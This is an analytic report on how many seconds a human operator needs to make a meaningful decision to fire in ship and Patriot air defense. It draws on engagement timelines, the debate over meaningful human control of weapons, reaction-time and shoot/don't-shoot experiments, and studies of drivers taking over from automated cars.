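# How many seconds a human needs for a meaningful decision to fire

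## What an engagement decision is and how its time is counted

An engagement decision is the choice of whether to fire at a particular contact, meaning an aircraft, missile, vessel or other object that sensors have detected. The crews of warships and ground-based air defense batteries may have minutes to decide, and sometimes only seconds. Radars find the contact, computers track it and often suggest what it is, and some weapons can then fire without further instruction. On many systems a person must still approve the shot or can still stop it. Since 2013, governments and campaigners have argued about what that person must be able to do for the approval to be meaningful, which depends partly on how much time the person has.

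### From detection to launch

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) sorts the parts of a ship's combat system into three groups: those that find and track targets, those that identify them and decide whether to engage, and those that carry out the engagement. Timing a person's part in this process requires a finer division: detection, tracking, identification, verification, the choice whether to engage, the order and the launch. A US Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, covers nearly all of these steps in one fictional engagement.

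In this scenario, a tactical action officer, who is responsible for a ship's weapons in the captain's absence, is on duty at two in the morning aboard a cruiser about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast. An alarm sounds. A receiver has detected a foreign radar signal from the direction of the coast, compared it with a stored library of signals and put a symbol on the screen. The officer tells the captain. Moments later the long-range search radar picks up a faint echo, which adds a distance to the direction. Detection is now complete, and so far the officer has only watched and reported.

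Computers do almost all of the tracking. Bath defines a track as the system's "sum total knowledge of an individual object": its position, speed, class and type, and, if known, whether it is friend or foe. The software builds a track by working out which radar measurements belong to the same object, then merging them with reports from other ships and aircraft. On the cruiser, a second radar adds height, course and speed within minutes, and the officer concludes that the contact is probably a single aircraft.

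Identification means deciding whether the contact is hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown. Here the receiver does most of this by matching the signal to an attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship missiles. Combat systems also apply a set of rules that the Navy calls identification doctrine. Bath explains that these rules fix in advance which further evidence the system needs before it treats an identification as conclusive. So other people have already settled part of the reasoning behind a label before the operator sees it.

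Verification means checking that label against evidence other than the report or recommendation that produced it. A crew might query the contact by IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio system in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded question) or compare its path with civil air routes. The officer in the training story does neither. The same receiver that supplied the label shows that the aircraft's radar has switched from searching to tracking a single target, and the officer takes this as a sign of imminent attack. The story is a simplified teaching example, so it isn't evidence that real crews skip the check. But it does illustrate that a crew can launch a guided missile without verifying the label, even though it needs a track to launch one.

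The officer next decides whether to fire by weighing the contact's behavior against the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a crew may use force. The officer finds hostile intent, picks a surface-to-air missile and informs the commander who runs air defense for the whole group. A computer calculates where the missile and aircraft will meet. The officer then gives the order, "batteries release", and the missile leaves the ship. According to a companion text, *The Fire Control Problem*, submarines, tanks and infantry go through the same basic functions.

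Fewer people are involved on land. The US Army's Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, has a control station with a crew of three. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) list a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator, and only the officer and the assistant work directly with the automated system. A battalion center coordinates several such stations. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes the engagement cycle in *Patriot Wars*. The radar detects and classifies the object, and people then add outside information, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether to fire.

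This division of labor is fairly new. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace how air defense operators moved from working the system by hand to supervising it. They warn that operators can lose situation awareness as a result, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what it will do next. An operator who watched a computer build a track may know less about it than one who built it by hand.

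### In the loop and on the loop

Patriot's two modes mark the main distinction in the debate. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, which puts the human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, which puts the human on the loop. These arrangements are adjacent levels on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it allows "a restricted time to veto".

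Operators in the loop and on the loop differ in what happens when they run out of time. If the operator is in the loop, the system doesn't fire without approval, so a real missile gets through. A system with an operator on the loop fires unless it is stopped, so it shoots at whatever it has classified as a threat, including a friendly aircraft it has misclassified.

Sources define "on the loop" differently. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons based on the operator's power to override. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, count a person as on the loop even when the system waits for approval, provided that the machine chose the target. They group approval with the power to override because, they argue, a required approval can become little more than a veto with a time limit when a system runs at machine speed.

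The same weapon can also fire by itself in some uses and require human authorization in others. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defense, searches, tracks, evaluates and fires by itself, and the Navy text *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes a manual override for the operator. But a British defense minister told Parliament in 2014, in a statement quoted by Bode and Watts, that a human has to authorize the release of weapons in UK operations, even with Phalanx. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts Phalanx, Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

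Speed is the usual reason for giving people a less direct role in engagements. Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic mode, accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for direct human participation. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, Ousborne wrote in 1993 that ship crews facing fast missiles would have to manage the system through rules set beforehand "rather than attempt to react to the threat in real time". People still make decisions under this arrangement, but about kinds of contact, hours or days before any particular contact appears.

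### Time available and time required

This report distinguishes time available from time required. Time available is the number of seconds from when the contact appears to the operator until the last moment a decision can still have an effect. It depends on sensor range, the contact's speed and how long the weapon takes to reach the contact. Time required is the number of seconds a person needs to complete a stated task at a stated level of accuracy. The definition includes accuracy because anyone can press a button quickly if errors don't matter. Both quantities differ from "reaction time" in naval engineering, which Ousborne defines as the interval from detection to missile launch and which includes time taken by both the machines and the crew.

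*Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981) considers a generous Cold War case, in which a missile launched from 100 nautical miles away travels at three times the speed of sound and arrives in about three minutes. In that time the defenders have to establish a track, identify it, evaluate the threat, decide whether to engage and with which ship, pass the order, lock on, compute a trajectory, launch, guide the interceptor, judge the result and fire again if it missed. Split evenly, the time allows fifteen seconds for each of these twelve steps. Phillips expected a group of ships to run several dozen such sequences at once.

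Missiles that skim the sea leave far less, because the curve of the earth hides them. The distance in kilometers at which a radar can first pick up a low object is roughly 4.12 times the sum of two square roots, those of the radar's height and the object's height in meters. Take a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m:

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6 km

Suppose also that an interceptor averages 800 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, and that the system needs 6 s to form a track. All these figures are illustrative and describe no particular ship. The two missile speeds are about 0.9 and 2.6 times the speed of sound.

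| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first detection to the ship | 92.1 s | 30.7 s |
| From first detection to the 5 km point | 75.5 s | 25.2 s |
| Minus the interceptor's flight | 6.3 s | 6.3 s |
| Minus tracking | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Left for people | about 63 s | about 13 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the people's share to about a fifth, because the interceptor and the tracking software take as long as before. The results are realistic in scale. The Navy text *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)* gives a total of under a minute from detecting an anti-ship cruise missile to engaging it. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, ran timelines and simulations for eighteen such missiles against a generic destroyer and concluded that attackers do better by flying lower and faster.

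Small changes in the assumptions change the answer considerably. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the Sea Sparrow, a common ship-defense missile, an average speed of 350 m/s. At that speed instead of 800 m/s, the crew has about 55 s against the slow missile and 5 s against the fast one. Some atmospheric conditions bend radar energy over the horizon, which can reveal a sea-skimmer many tens of miles further out, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security center. Every extra 10 km of warning adds 33 s in the slow case and 11 s in the fast one. Radar clutter near a coast reduces the warning.

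Then there is the second shot. If the crew wants time to fire again after a miss, the first interceptor has to leave earlier. Under the same assumptions, and with no time at all for judging whether the first shot hit, the slow missile still leaves about 55 s for people. The fast one leaves nothing: the first launch would have to come before the six seconds of tracking were over. Commanders have good reason to want that second chance. Bath gives a simplified formula for the probability of destroying every missile in a raid:

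P = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]ᵐ

Here p is the probability that one shot succeeds, n the number of successive chances at each missile and m the number of missiles. If p is 0.7 and there are five missiles, the probability of stopping all of them is 17 percent with one chance at each and 62 percent with two. Bath also reports that certainty about a contact's identity grows as it comes closer, so waiting improves identification but leaves fewer chances to shoot.

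When an interceptor can be aborted in flight, as on Patriot, an operator on the loop can object until it reaches the missile. If the system fires as soon as tracking ends, the operator has about 23 s to object in the case of the slow missile, compared with the 63 s an operator in the loop had to approve firing. If the interceptor cannot be aborted, the operator has no time to object once the track is firm.

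The 13 seconds apply only if the contact really is a missile travelling at 900 m/s. A crew that has not yet identified the contact cannot calculate how much time it has, so it must assume something about the contact to decide how long it can spend identifying it.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

British officials had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" began as an objection that this promise was too loose. It appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organization that campaigns on weapons law. The group published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its announcement, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). Article 36 pointed to a 2011 Ministry of Defence document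 that called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The group argued that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so "human control" without an adjective rules out almost nothing.

Article 36's 2013 paper called for three things in each individual attack: adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a human operator to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. None of these specifies a number of seconds, but the paper addresses time indirectly when it says that control stops being meaningful if a system carries out multiple attacks that each require "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". Article 36 (2015) stated the minimum more bluntly, saying that control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

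Later definitions made time more relevant by describing the thinking an operator must do. Bode and Watts cite the view that humans must deliberate about a target before starting any attack. They add three conditions of their own: the operator must understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinize the machine's choice. Training can do much of the first in advance, but the other two concern a contact that has just appeared, so an operator can meet them only in the time available.

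Not everyone accepts that the work has to happen then. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed early on that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without its original ending, "over individual attacks", so people could use it to mean control over a weapon system as a whole. On that reading, a crew might exercise control by deciding where, when and against what to switch a weapon on. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots itself suggested in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to fall within the bounds of meaningful human control, since they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and allow an override. Bode and Watts reply that the override means little if the operator cannot follow what the system is doing. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject the concept for military use because it assumes that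 people will micromanage machines. They also report that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The change of wording leaves open how many seconds judgment takes. Where a procedure relies on a person to approve or stop a particular attack, two questions remain. The first is how long the person needs to identify the contact, check the identification and choose to fire or hold, with a tolerable rate of error. The second is when an approval stops being a judgment and becomes a reflexive confirmation that the operator would have given whatever the evidence showed. Setting a minimum number of seconds in law would require answers to both.

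## The fastest human responses and what they leave out

An operator who approves an attack before they could have seen what was on the screen hasn't judged anything. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have measured how quickly people can see and respond. Their tasks are far simpler than deciding whether to fire, so the results give only a lower limit on the time that decision requires.

### Reacting, choosing and stopping

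Simple reaction time is how long a person takes to make one fixed response to one expected signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand for *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015). Each person kept a finger on a gaming mouse and clicked whenever a bold bull's-eye appeared, every one to two seconds. They took 231 ms on average, or 213 ms after the researchers subtracted the delays in the monitor and mouse. The researchers also timed how fast each person could tap a finger and used this to estimate that noticing the bull's-eye took about 131 ms. Reaction time increased by only about half a millisecond per year of age.

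People respond slightly faster to sounds than to visual signals. The healthy adults in *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances* averaged 211 ms for a sound and 250 ms for a visual signal. Equipment can add more time than the reaction itself takes. In *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing*, a touchscreen setup added about 400 ms to simulated responses. Anyone who times approvals from a console's log would have to correct for this delay.

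Woods's volunteers had to click whenever anything appeared, so they didn't need to identify it. Woods and colleagues suspect that some of the fastest valid clicks came from people who had started to move before they saw the bull's-eye, but the log doesn't show which clicks were anticipations and which were quick reactions.

Responses take longer when a person has to choose between them. *Information Theory and Cognition* traces this finding to an experiment of 1885 by Merkel, a German philosopher, whose subjects rested their fingers on ten keys. Each finger had its own numeral, and the subject lifted the finger that matched the numeral on display. The psychologist William Hick later noticed that the time rises with the logarithm of the number of options. The usual modern form of Hick's law is:

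time = a + b log₂ n

Here n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for seeing and moving, and b is the extra time that each doubling of n adds. Suppose that a is 200 ms and b is 150 ms, which are realistic round figures for unpracticed people. Choosing between two options, such as fire and hold, then takes 350 ms. Choosing among four identifications (hostile, friendly, civilian or unknown) takes 500 ms, only 150 ms longer.

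The value of b depends heavily on the task. In *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, people's eye movements started only about 40 ms later when they had two targets to choose from instead of one. Practice can remove the effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people took no longer with more options. Extra options slow people partly because each option then comes up less often. In *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects*, van 't Wout (2017) held constant how often and how recently some of the stimuli had appeared, and the effect of extra options on those stimuli shrank by about two-thirds. Crews probably gain the same speed on displays they drill every week, but not on unusual contacts, which they have rarely seen.

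Stop-signal reaction time measures how long a person takes to cancel an action they have already begun. A successful stop leaves no response to time, so researchers have to infer how long stopping took. The military volunteers in *Effects of cervical transcutaneous Vagus Nerve Stimulation (ctVNS) on military cognitive performance* pressed a left or right key to match an arrow. On a quarter of trials, a tone shortly after the arrow told them not to press. The software moved the tone earlier or later in steps of 50 ms until each person failed to stop half the time. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* describes the underlying theory, in which the process that produces the press races a separate process that stops it. When a person stops half the time, the two processes finish, on average, at the same time. So if someone usually presses 480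 ms after the arrow, and stops half the time when the tone comes 250 ms after it, stopping takes them 230 ms. Estimates for healthy young adults usually fall between about 200 and 250 ms.

An operator in the loop who is about to press "approve" can therefore still hold back if a reason arrives about a quarter of a second before the press. This doesn't apply to an operator on the loop, because the machine is acting and stopping it takes a new action. No tone signals the machine's mistake either, so the operator has to discover it first.

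### How accuracy grows with time

None of these measures shows how good a response is. Researchers measure that with d′ ("d-prime"), a score for how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart. A hit is a correct "yes", such as calling an armed man armed, and a false alarm is an incorrect "yes". The score is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a score of 0, while 93 percent hits and 7 percent false alarms give a score of about 3.

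Researchers can trace how d′ changes with time by controlling when people answer. In the method that *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes, a person looks at an image and waits for a tone, then has to respond within about 300 ms. Varying the delay before the tone gives accuracy at different moments. The results usually fit this curve:

d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ))) for t > δ, and 0 before that

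The variable t is the time since the image appeared. The intercept, δ, is when useful information first becomes available, and before then the person can only guess. The ceiling, λ, is the best score the person would reach with unlimited time. The rate, β, determines how fast the score approaches that ceiling. Accuracy reaches about 63 percent of its ceiling at time δ + 1/β (*Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*).

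For example, suppose that λ is 3, β is 2 per second, δ is 0.3 s, and the person is equally likely to make either kind of error.

| Time since the image appeared | d′ | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 s | 0.99 | 31% |
| 0.8 s | 1.90 | 17% |
| 1.3 s | 2.59 | 10% |
| 2.3 s | 2.95 | 7.0% |
| Unlimited | 3.00 | 6.7% |

The curve starts at 0.3 s and rises smoothly toward a ceiling of 3. Each half second closes 63 percent of the remaining gap, so early half seconds add much more than later ones. No point on the curve marks where guessing ends and judging begins. A rule-maker who wanted to draw a line at 1.3 s instead of 1.2 s would need some other reason, such as how much harm a mistake does.

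Solving the equation for time gives the time required for any chosen level of accuracy:

t = δ − (1/β) ln(1 − d′/λ)

In this example, the person needs about 1.3 s to reduce the error rate to 10 percent, 1.7 s for 8 percent and 2.4 s for 7 percent. They can never reach 5 percent, because that takes a d′ of about 3.3 and their ceiling is 3. After the first few seconds, more time with the same image would not help. Only better evidence would raise the ceiling, and the crew may get it by waiting for the aircraft to come closer.

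*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reports that faster choices are less accurate in animals from insects to primates. One reason this matters for weapons is that people and animals under time pressure begin preparing a movement early, whether or not they have seen enough to choose it. Salinas, Scerra and colleagues (2014) found this in experiments on urgent choices, reported in *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task*. The choices ranged from random to fully informed, depending on how long the subjects could look before moving.

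### What a quarter-second glance picks up

In a radiology study, *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) showed chest X-rays to four trained observers for 0.25 s, 1 s, 4 s or as long as they liked. Forty of the patients had obvious lung cancers, forty had subtle ones and forty were healthy. The researchers compared detection rates at the point where observers wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy patients.

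| Viewing time | Obvious cancers found | Subtle cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 70% | 30% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 74% |

Finding 70 percent of obvious cancers at a glance is impressive. Finding 30 percent of subtle ones is much less so, because flagging one X-ray in five at random would find 20 percent of them. The contrast is clearer in d′. For obvious cancers, the glance raised observers' d′ from 0 to about 1.4, nearly half of their ceiling of 2.9. For subtle cancers, it raised d′ to only 0.3, about a fifth of a ceiling of 1.5. A quarter of a second can therefore reveal a lot or almost nothing, depending on how plain the evidence is, and an observer doesn't know beforehand which kind of image is coming.

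Oestmann and colleagues also found that detection fell considerably when observers had less than four seconds, even though they had only a still picture to examine and one question to answer. With unlimited time, observers still missed 26 percent of the subtle cases. A person can look directly at a lesion and still not recognize it. In *Detection or decision errors?*, which recorded the eye movements of people searching chest X-rays, observers had looked directly at most of the small lesions.

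Observers saw the X-ray for only 0.25 s, but they could presumably keep thinking after it disappeared. A glance also works better on a still image than a moving one. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) argue that less than a second is probably too short for moving traffic, because drivers have to look at several places in turn.

### Shoot or don't shoot

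Psychologists studying racial bias in police shootings built a video game that comes closer to an engagement decision. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) showed students a series of street scenes, parks and station halls. Without warning, a man appeared in one of them holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet or a phone. Players pressed "shoot" or "don't shoot". They earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one.

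The students had 850 ms to respond and were wrong on about 4 percent of trials. On average, they took about 550 ms to shoot correctly and about 630 ms to hold fire correctly. In a second experiment, the researchers cut the deadline to 630 ms and paid players by the point. Errors rose to about 12 percent and d′ fell from 3.3 to 2.5. The 12 percent excludes six images that misled an unusual number of players, including one of an unarmed man whom more than 90 percent of them shot.

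Police officers do better than civilians at the game, but the deadline affects them too. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) tested 237 officers and 127 civilians with the 850 ms deadline, then a smaller group with 630 ms. With the longer deadline, players answered wrongly on 4.7 percent of trials and ran out of time on 4.8 percent. With the shorter one, the figures were 16 and 17 percent. The share of trials answered correctly in time therefore fell from about 90 percent to 67 percent when the deadline was 220 ms shorter. Denver officers' d′ was about 3.5 with the longer deadline and 2.3 with the shorter one, while civilians' was 3.2 and 1.4. Different people played each version, so the size of the drop is approximate.

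In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) analyzed four more sets of data from students. With 750 ms to respond, players were wrong about 11 percent of the time. In the largest experiment, with a 630 ms deadline, players shot 28 to 31 percent of the unarmed men and failed to shoot 22 to 24 percent of the armed ones.

The researchers explained the effect with a model in which a person collects noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. When the deadline was shorter, players lowered their thresholds and so accepted weaker evidence. The distance between the "shoot" and "don't shoot" thresholds was 1.36 in the model's units at 850 ms, 1.10 at 750 ms and about 1.0 at 630 ms. Players also picked up weaker evidence per moment under shorter deadlines, and both changes made them less accurate.

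Time pressure also changed which mistakes people made. In the 2007 experiments, Correll and colleagues found that players were more inclined to shoot when the deadline was shorter, and that civilians were more inclined to shoot than officers were. The scoring encouraged this, since players lost twice as many points for failing to shoot an armed man as for shooting an unarmed one. When people have too little evidence, they seem to risk the mistake they fear less. A ship's crew that expects a missile has a similar incentive, though we can't tell from the game how strongly it would affect them.

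Players also relied on race. In the 2002 experiments with the 630 ms deadline, students shot about 16 percent of the unarmed Black men and 12 percent of the unarmed white men. With 850 ms, the bias appeared mainly in how fast they responded. Later results vary in the details. *Pulling away from the trigger* (2024) found a racial difference for armed men and none for unarmed men. In *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* (2026), police officers and civilians were quicker and more accurate at shooting armed men when the men were Arab. Race was irrelevant to the correct answer in all of these games, and many players in the first ones couldn't recognize the faces afterward. An expectation can therefore influence a half-second decision even if the person hasn't studied what triggered it.

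When students in the 2007 study played twice in a day, they improved in the second round, but the gain was gone when they came back two days later. Among officers from across the country, those with more training in live simulated building searches were slightly better at telling armed men from unarmed men. Classroom teaching and firing-range practice made no measurable difference.

### What the experiments leave out

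Players of the shooting game could choose correctly about 95 percent of the time in roughly 0.6 s. In the earlier example, a missile flying at 900 m/s left a crew about 13 s, more than twenty times as long. If 13 s is too short for a crew, it must be because they have to do work that the game doesn't include.

One omission is doubtful evidence. The gun or phone was small, about 0.2 percent of the visual field according to Correll and colleagues, but visible. An air defense operator sees only a symbol, which may be wrong. Pleskac and colleagues tested a mild form of doubt by blurring the objects in one experiment. Players then failed to shoot 13 percent of armed men instead of 9 percent, and took about 30 ms longer to shoot correctly. But players could see that the objects were blurred, whereas an operator can't tell from a crisp symbol that its label is wrong.

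Players also couldn't check what they saw by questioning the man, asking for a second camera angle or comparing him with a list of people who were supposed to be there. Everything relevant was in one image, so they finished as soon as they recognized the object. Verification takes at least as long as the outside evidence takes to arrive, however skilled someone is at recognizing objects. For example, a radio call to an unidentified aircraft is useless unless the crew allows time for a reply.

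The reaction times above also leave out any time for talking. Each player sat alone with two buttons, but the members of a ship's or Patriot crew have to hear and understand one another, and they may disagree. Even a short spoken sentence takes longer than the whole decision in the game.

Hostile targets were also far more common in the game than in most real surveillance. Half of the men were armed, and players learned after every trial whether they had been right. An operator may watch civil aircraft for months without seeing an attack, and rarely finds out so quickly whether holding fire was right.

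Before the game, the researchers told players that any armed man was an imminent threat and that they should shoot him as quickly as possible. This settled in advance whether shooting was justified, so players only had to recognize a gun and did not have to consider whether the man holding it was an off-duty police officer. Rules of engagement seldom make the decision that simple. A crew that has correctly identified a military aircraft may still have to judge whether its pilot intends to attack, whether force is necessary and who else the missile might hit.

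## How long it takes to understand an unfamiliar situation

Unlike a player of the shooting game, an air defense operator needs to know what else is nearby, how it is moving and what it will probably do next. The closest measurements of how long this takes come from studies of automated cars, where someone who has been reading or playing a game suddenly has to take over driving in traffic they haven't been watching.

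### Measuring awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose an unknown aircraft is 60 km from a ship and flying toward it at 250 m/s. Perception is noticing the aircraft's position, course and speed. Comprehension is realizing that it has left the civil air route, and projection is working out that it will be 10 km away in a little over three minutes. An error at one level affects the levels above it, so an operator who misreads the course will also get the forecast wrong.

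Endsley also developed the most widely used test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, asks the person what was happening, and checks the answers against the simulator's records. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) gave this test to 24 US Army aviators doing four cockpit-like tasks at once with a computer's help. They tested perception by asking which monitoring lights were on, comprehension by asking which tasks the computer had handled in the previous round, and projection by asking how many seconds remained until the next on-screen prompt.

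The main objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory as well as awareness. Lu and colleagues, who used a similar method with drivers, cite an experiment in which people forgot where cars had been while they were still answering. They also cite several studies in which people with higher SAGAT scores did better at the task, so the test seems to measure something useful. But a single freeze shows only what a person knows at that moment, so researchers have to vary how long people watch before the freeze to find out how long the knowledge took to acquire.

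### What drivers learn in 20 seconds

Lu and colleagues tested 34 licensed drivers aged 20 to 31 at an engineering university. Each person watched 24 animated clips showing the view from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane of a three-lane highway. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 s and showed four or six other cars. When the screen went black, the person had unlimited time to rebuild the scene by placing cars on a road seen from above and marking each one as slower than their own car, equally fast or faster.

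| What people had to judge | When longer clips stopped helping measurably |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 s |
| How many cars there were | 7 s |
| Where the cars were | 12 s |
| Whether each car was slower or faster | Still improving at 20 s |

Some scenes were harder than others, so the researchers also showed two groups clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times. The group with the longer clip judged speeds better in 23 of the 24 scenes.

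Speed took longest because people had to find the cars before they could follow them. Eye tracking fits this: in the first few seconds, people divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, and later they switched between the two less often. The clips also made speed hard to judge, because the other cars' speeds differed from the viewer's by at most 2.5 m/s, and some by only 1.25 m/s. A car going 1.25 m/s faster gains less than 9 m in 7 s, which is hard to notice when it is 80 m away. The 20 s result therefore depends partly on the speeds the researchers chose. A radar operator avoids this difficulty because the tracking software displays each contact's speed.

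The other figures may be too low for real driving. The cars in the experiments never changed lanes or speed, and participants hadn't been distracted beforehand and knew exactly what they would have to report. Participants also didn't have to understand which cars mattered or decide what to do. Lu and colleagues concluded that the necessary warning time depends too much on the complexity of the traffic to give a general figure.

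People who said they had enough time did not rebuild the scenes measurably better than those who said they hadn't. An operator's claim to have had enough time to understand a situation is therefore weak evidence that they understood it.

### Choosing without the whole picture

A driver can avoid a crash without knowing where every car is. The second experiment in *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) added an emergency and a decision. Thirty-two people watched clips in which the car ahead sometimes braked to a stop. They then had 5 s to choose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or leave the automation in control. Cars in the next lanes could block the way left, right or both.

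People chose poorly after 1 s clips. After clips of 3 to 9 s, they chose correctly about 95 percent of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80 percent when there was one. Clips longer than 3 s didn't help much with the hazards, probably because the blocking cars became apparent only at the end.

Many people chose correctly without being able to describe the situation. In the scenes where a car blocked the left lane and the right was clear, people correctly steered right 90 times. In 31 percent of these cases, the person didn't place a nearby car in the left lane afterward. People who made the wrong choice remembered that car slightly more often. Perhaps some of those who chose correctly only needed to see the gap on the right, while others forgot the car or guessed. An operator may therefore have had good grounds for a decision even if they can't reconstruct the display after an engagement,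 and being able to reconstruct it doesn't show that they decided well.

Speed was an exception. People who judged the other cars' speeds better also tended to make better decisions, whereas knowing the number or positions of the cars made no measurable difference. This makes sense if good decisions depend on predicting where cars will be, which requires some idea of their speed. But the correlation between speed judgments and decisions was moderate (0.43) and did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

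The emergency also narrowed people's attention when time was very short. At the end of the one-second clips, 48 percent of people were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was no hazard, but 10 percent if there was one. Psychologists call this weapon focus, after witnesses who remember a robber's gun and little else. A warship's crew could similarly concentrate on an apparent attacker and miss an airliner nearby.

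### Taking the controls is faster than understanding

When an automated car needs the driver to take over, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message. *When Context Dominates* (2026) divides the driver's response into regaining awareness, interpreting the request and physically taking the controls again. These steps take different amounts of time. In a simulator experiment that Lu and colleagues cite, drivers looked up after 0.5 s on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 s and checked a mirror after about 3 s.

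Researchers disagree about which moment counts as taking over. Some measure the time until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, uses the first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by steering or braking above a small threshold. It sets aside hands-on-wheel times partly because they barely change from one situation to another and seem closer to a reflex. Pressing an approval button is similarly ambiguous, because a log would record the same event whether or not the operator had understood the situation.

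Takeover time may not clearly reflect how well a driver understands the situation. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and switched modes sooner. But once the researchers controlled for the drivers' spare mental capacity, awareness did little to explain when they first acted consciously.

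A better test is whether drivers look for dangers they can't yet see. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues had drivers do another task for more than a minute without looking at the road. The drivers then had to take control 4, 6, 8 or 12 s before reaching a place where a hazard might emerge, such as a spot that could hide a pedestrian. Eye tracking showed whether they looked there. A comparison group who drove throughout detected nearly 40 percent more of these hazards than the group with 4 s. Drivers needed at least 8 s to match the comparison group.

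In a similar Dutch experiment, which Lu and colleagues cite in their 2020 paper, people playing a computer game received shorter warnings. They looked at 29 percent of the potential hazards with a 4 s warning and 47 percent with a 6 s warning.

Keeping the car on the road takes less time. Another experiment tested 27 drivers who had no other task and mostly watched the road. The car abruptly returned control 2, 5 or 8 s before a lane closure on a curve. Of the nine drivers given 2 s, three left the lane, but none of those given 5 or 8 s did. Five seconds were therefore enough for these attentive drivers to steer around an obvious obstacle, while the distracted drivers needed 8 s to anticipate a hidden hazard. The two groups differed too much to compare directly, but anyone who sets a standard for weapons must still specify which of these abilities an operator needs.

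### Averages and the slowest people

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. People were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a phone or tablet, when they had already practiced a takeover, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Times varied more where the average was higher.

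Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that even the 19.79 s figure is an average, so some drivers could have taken much longer. They add that the analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long each of 26 drivers took to regain control at 70 mph in ordinary motorway traffic, with no emergency. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 s, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers who had been busy with another task were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for the full range of drivers, because a system built around the average driver doesn't work for the slowest ones.

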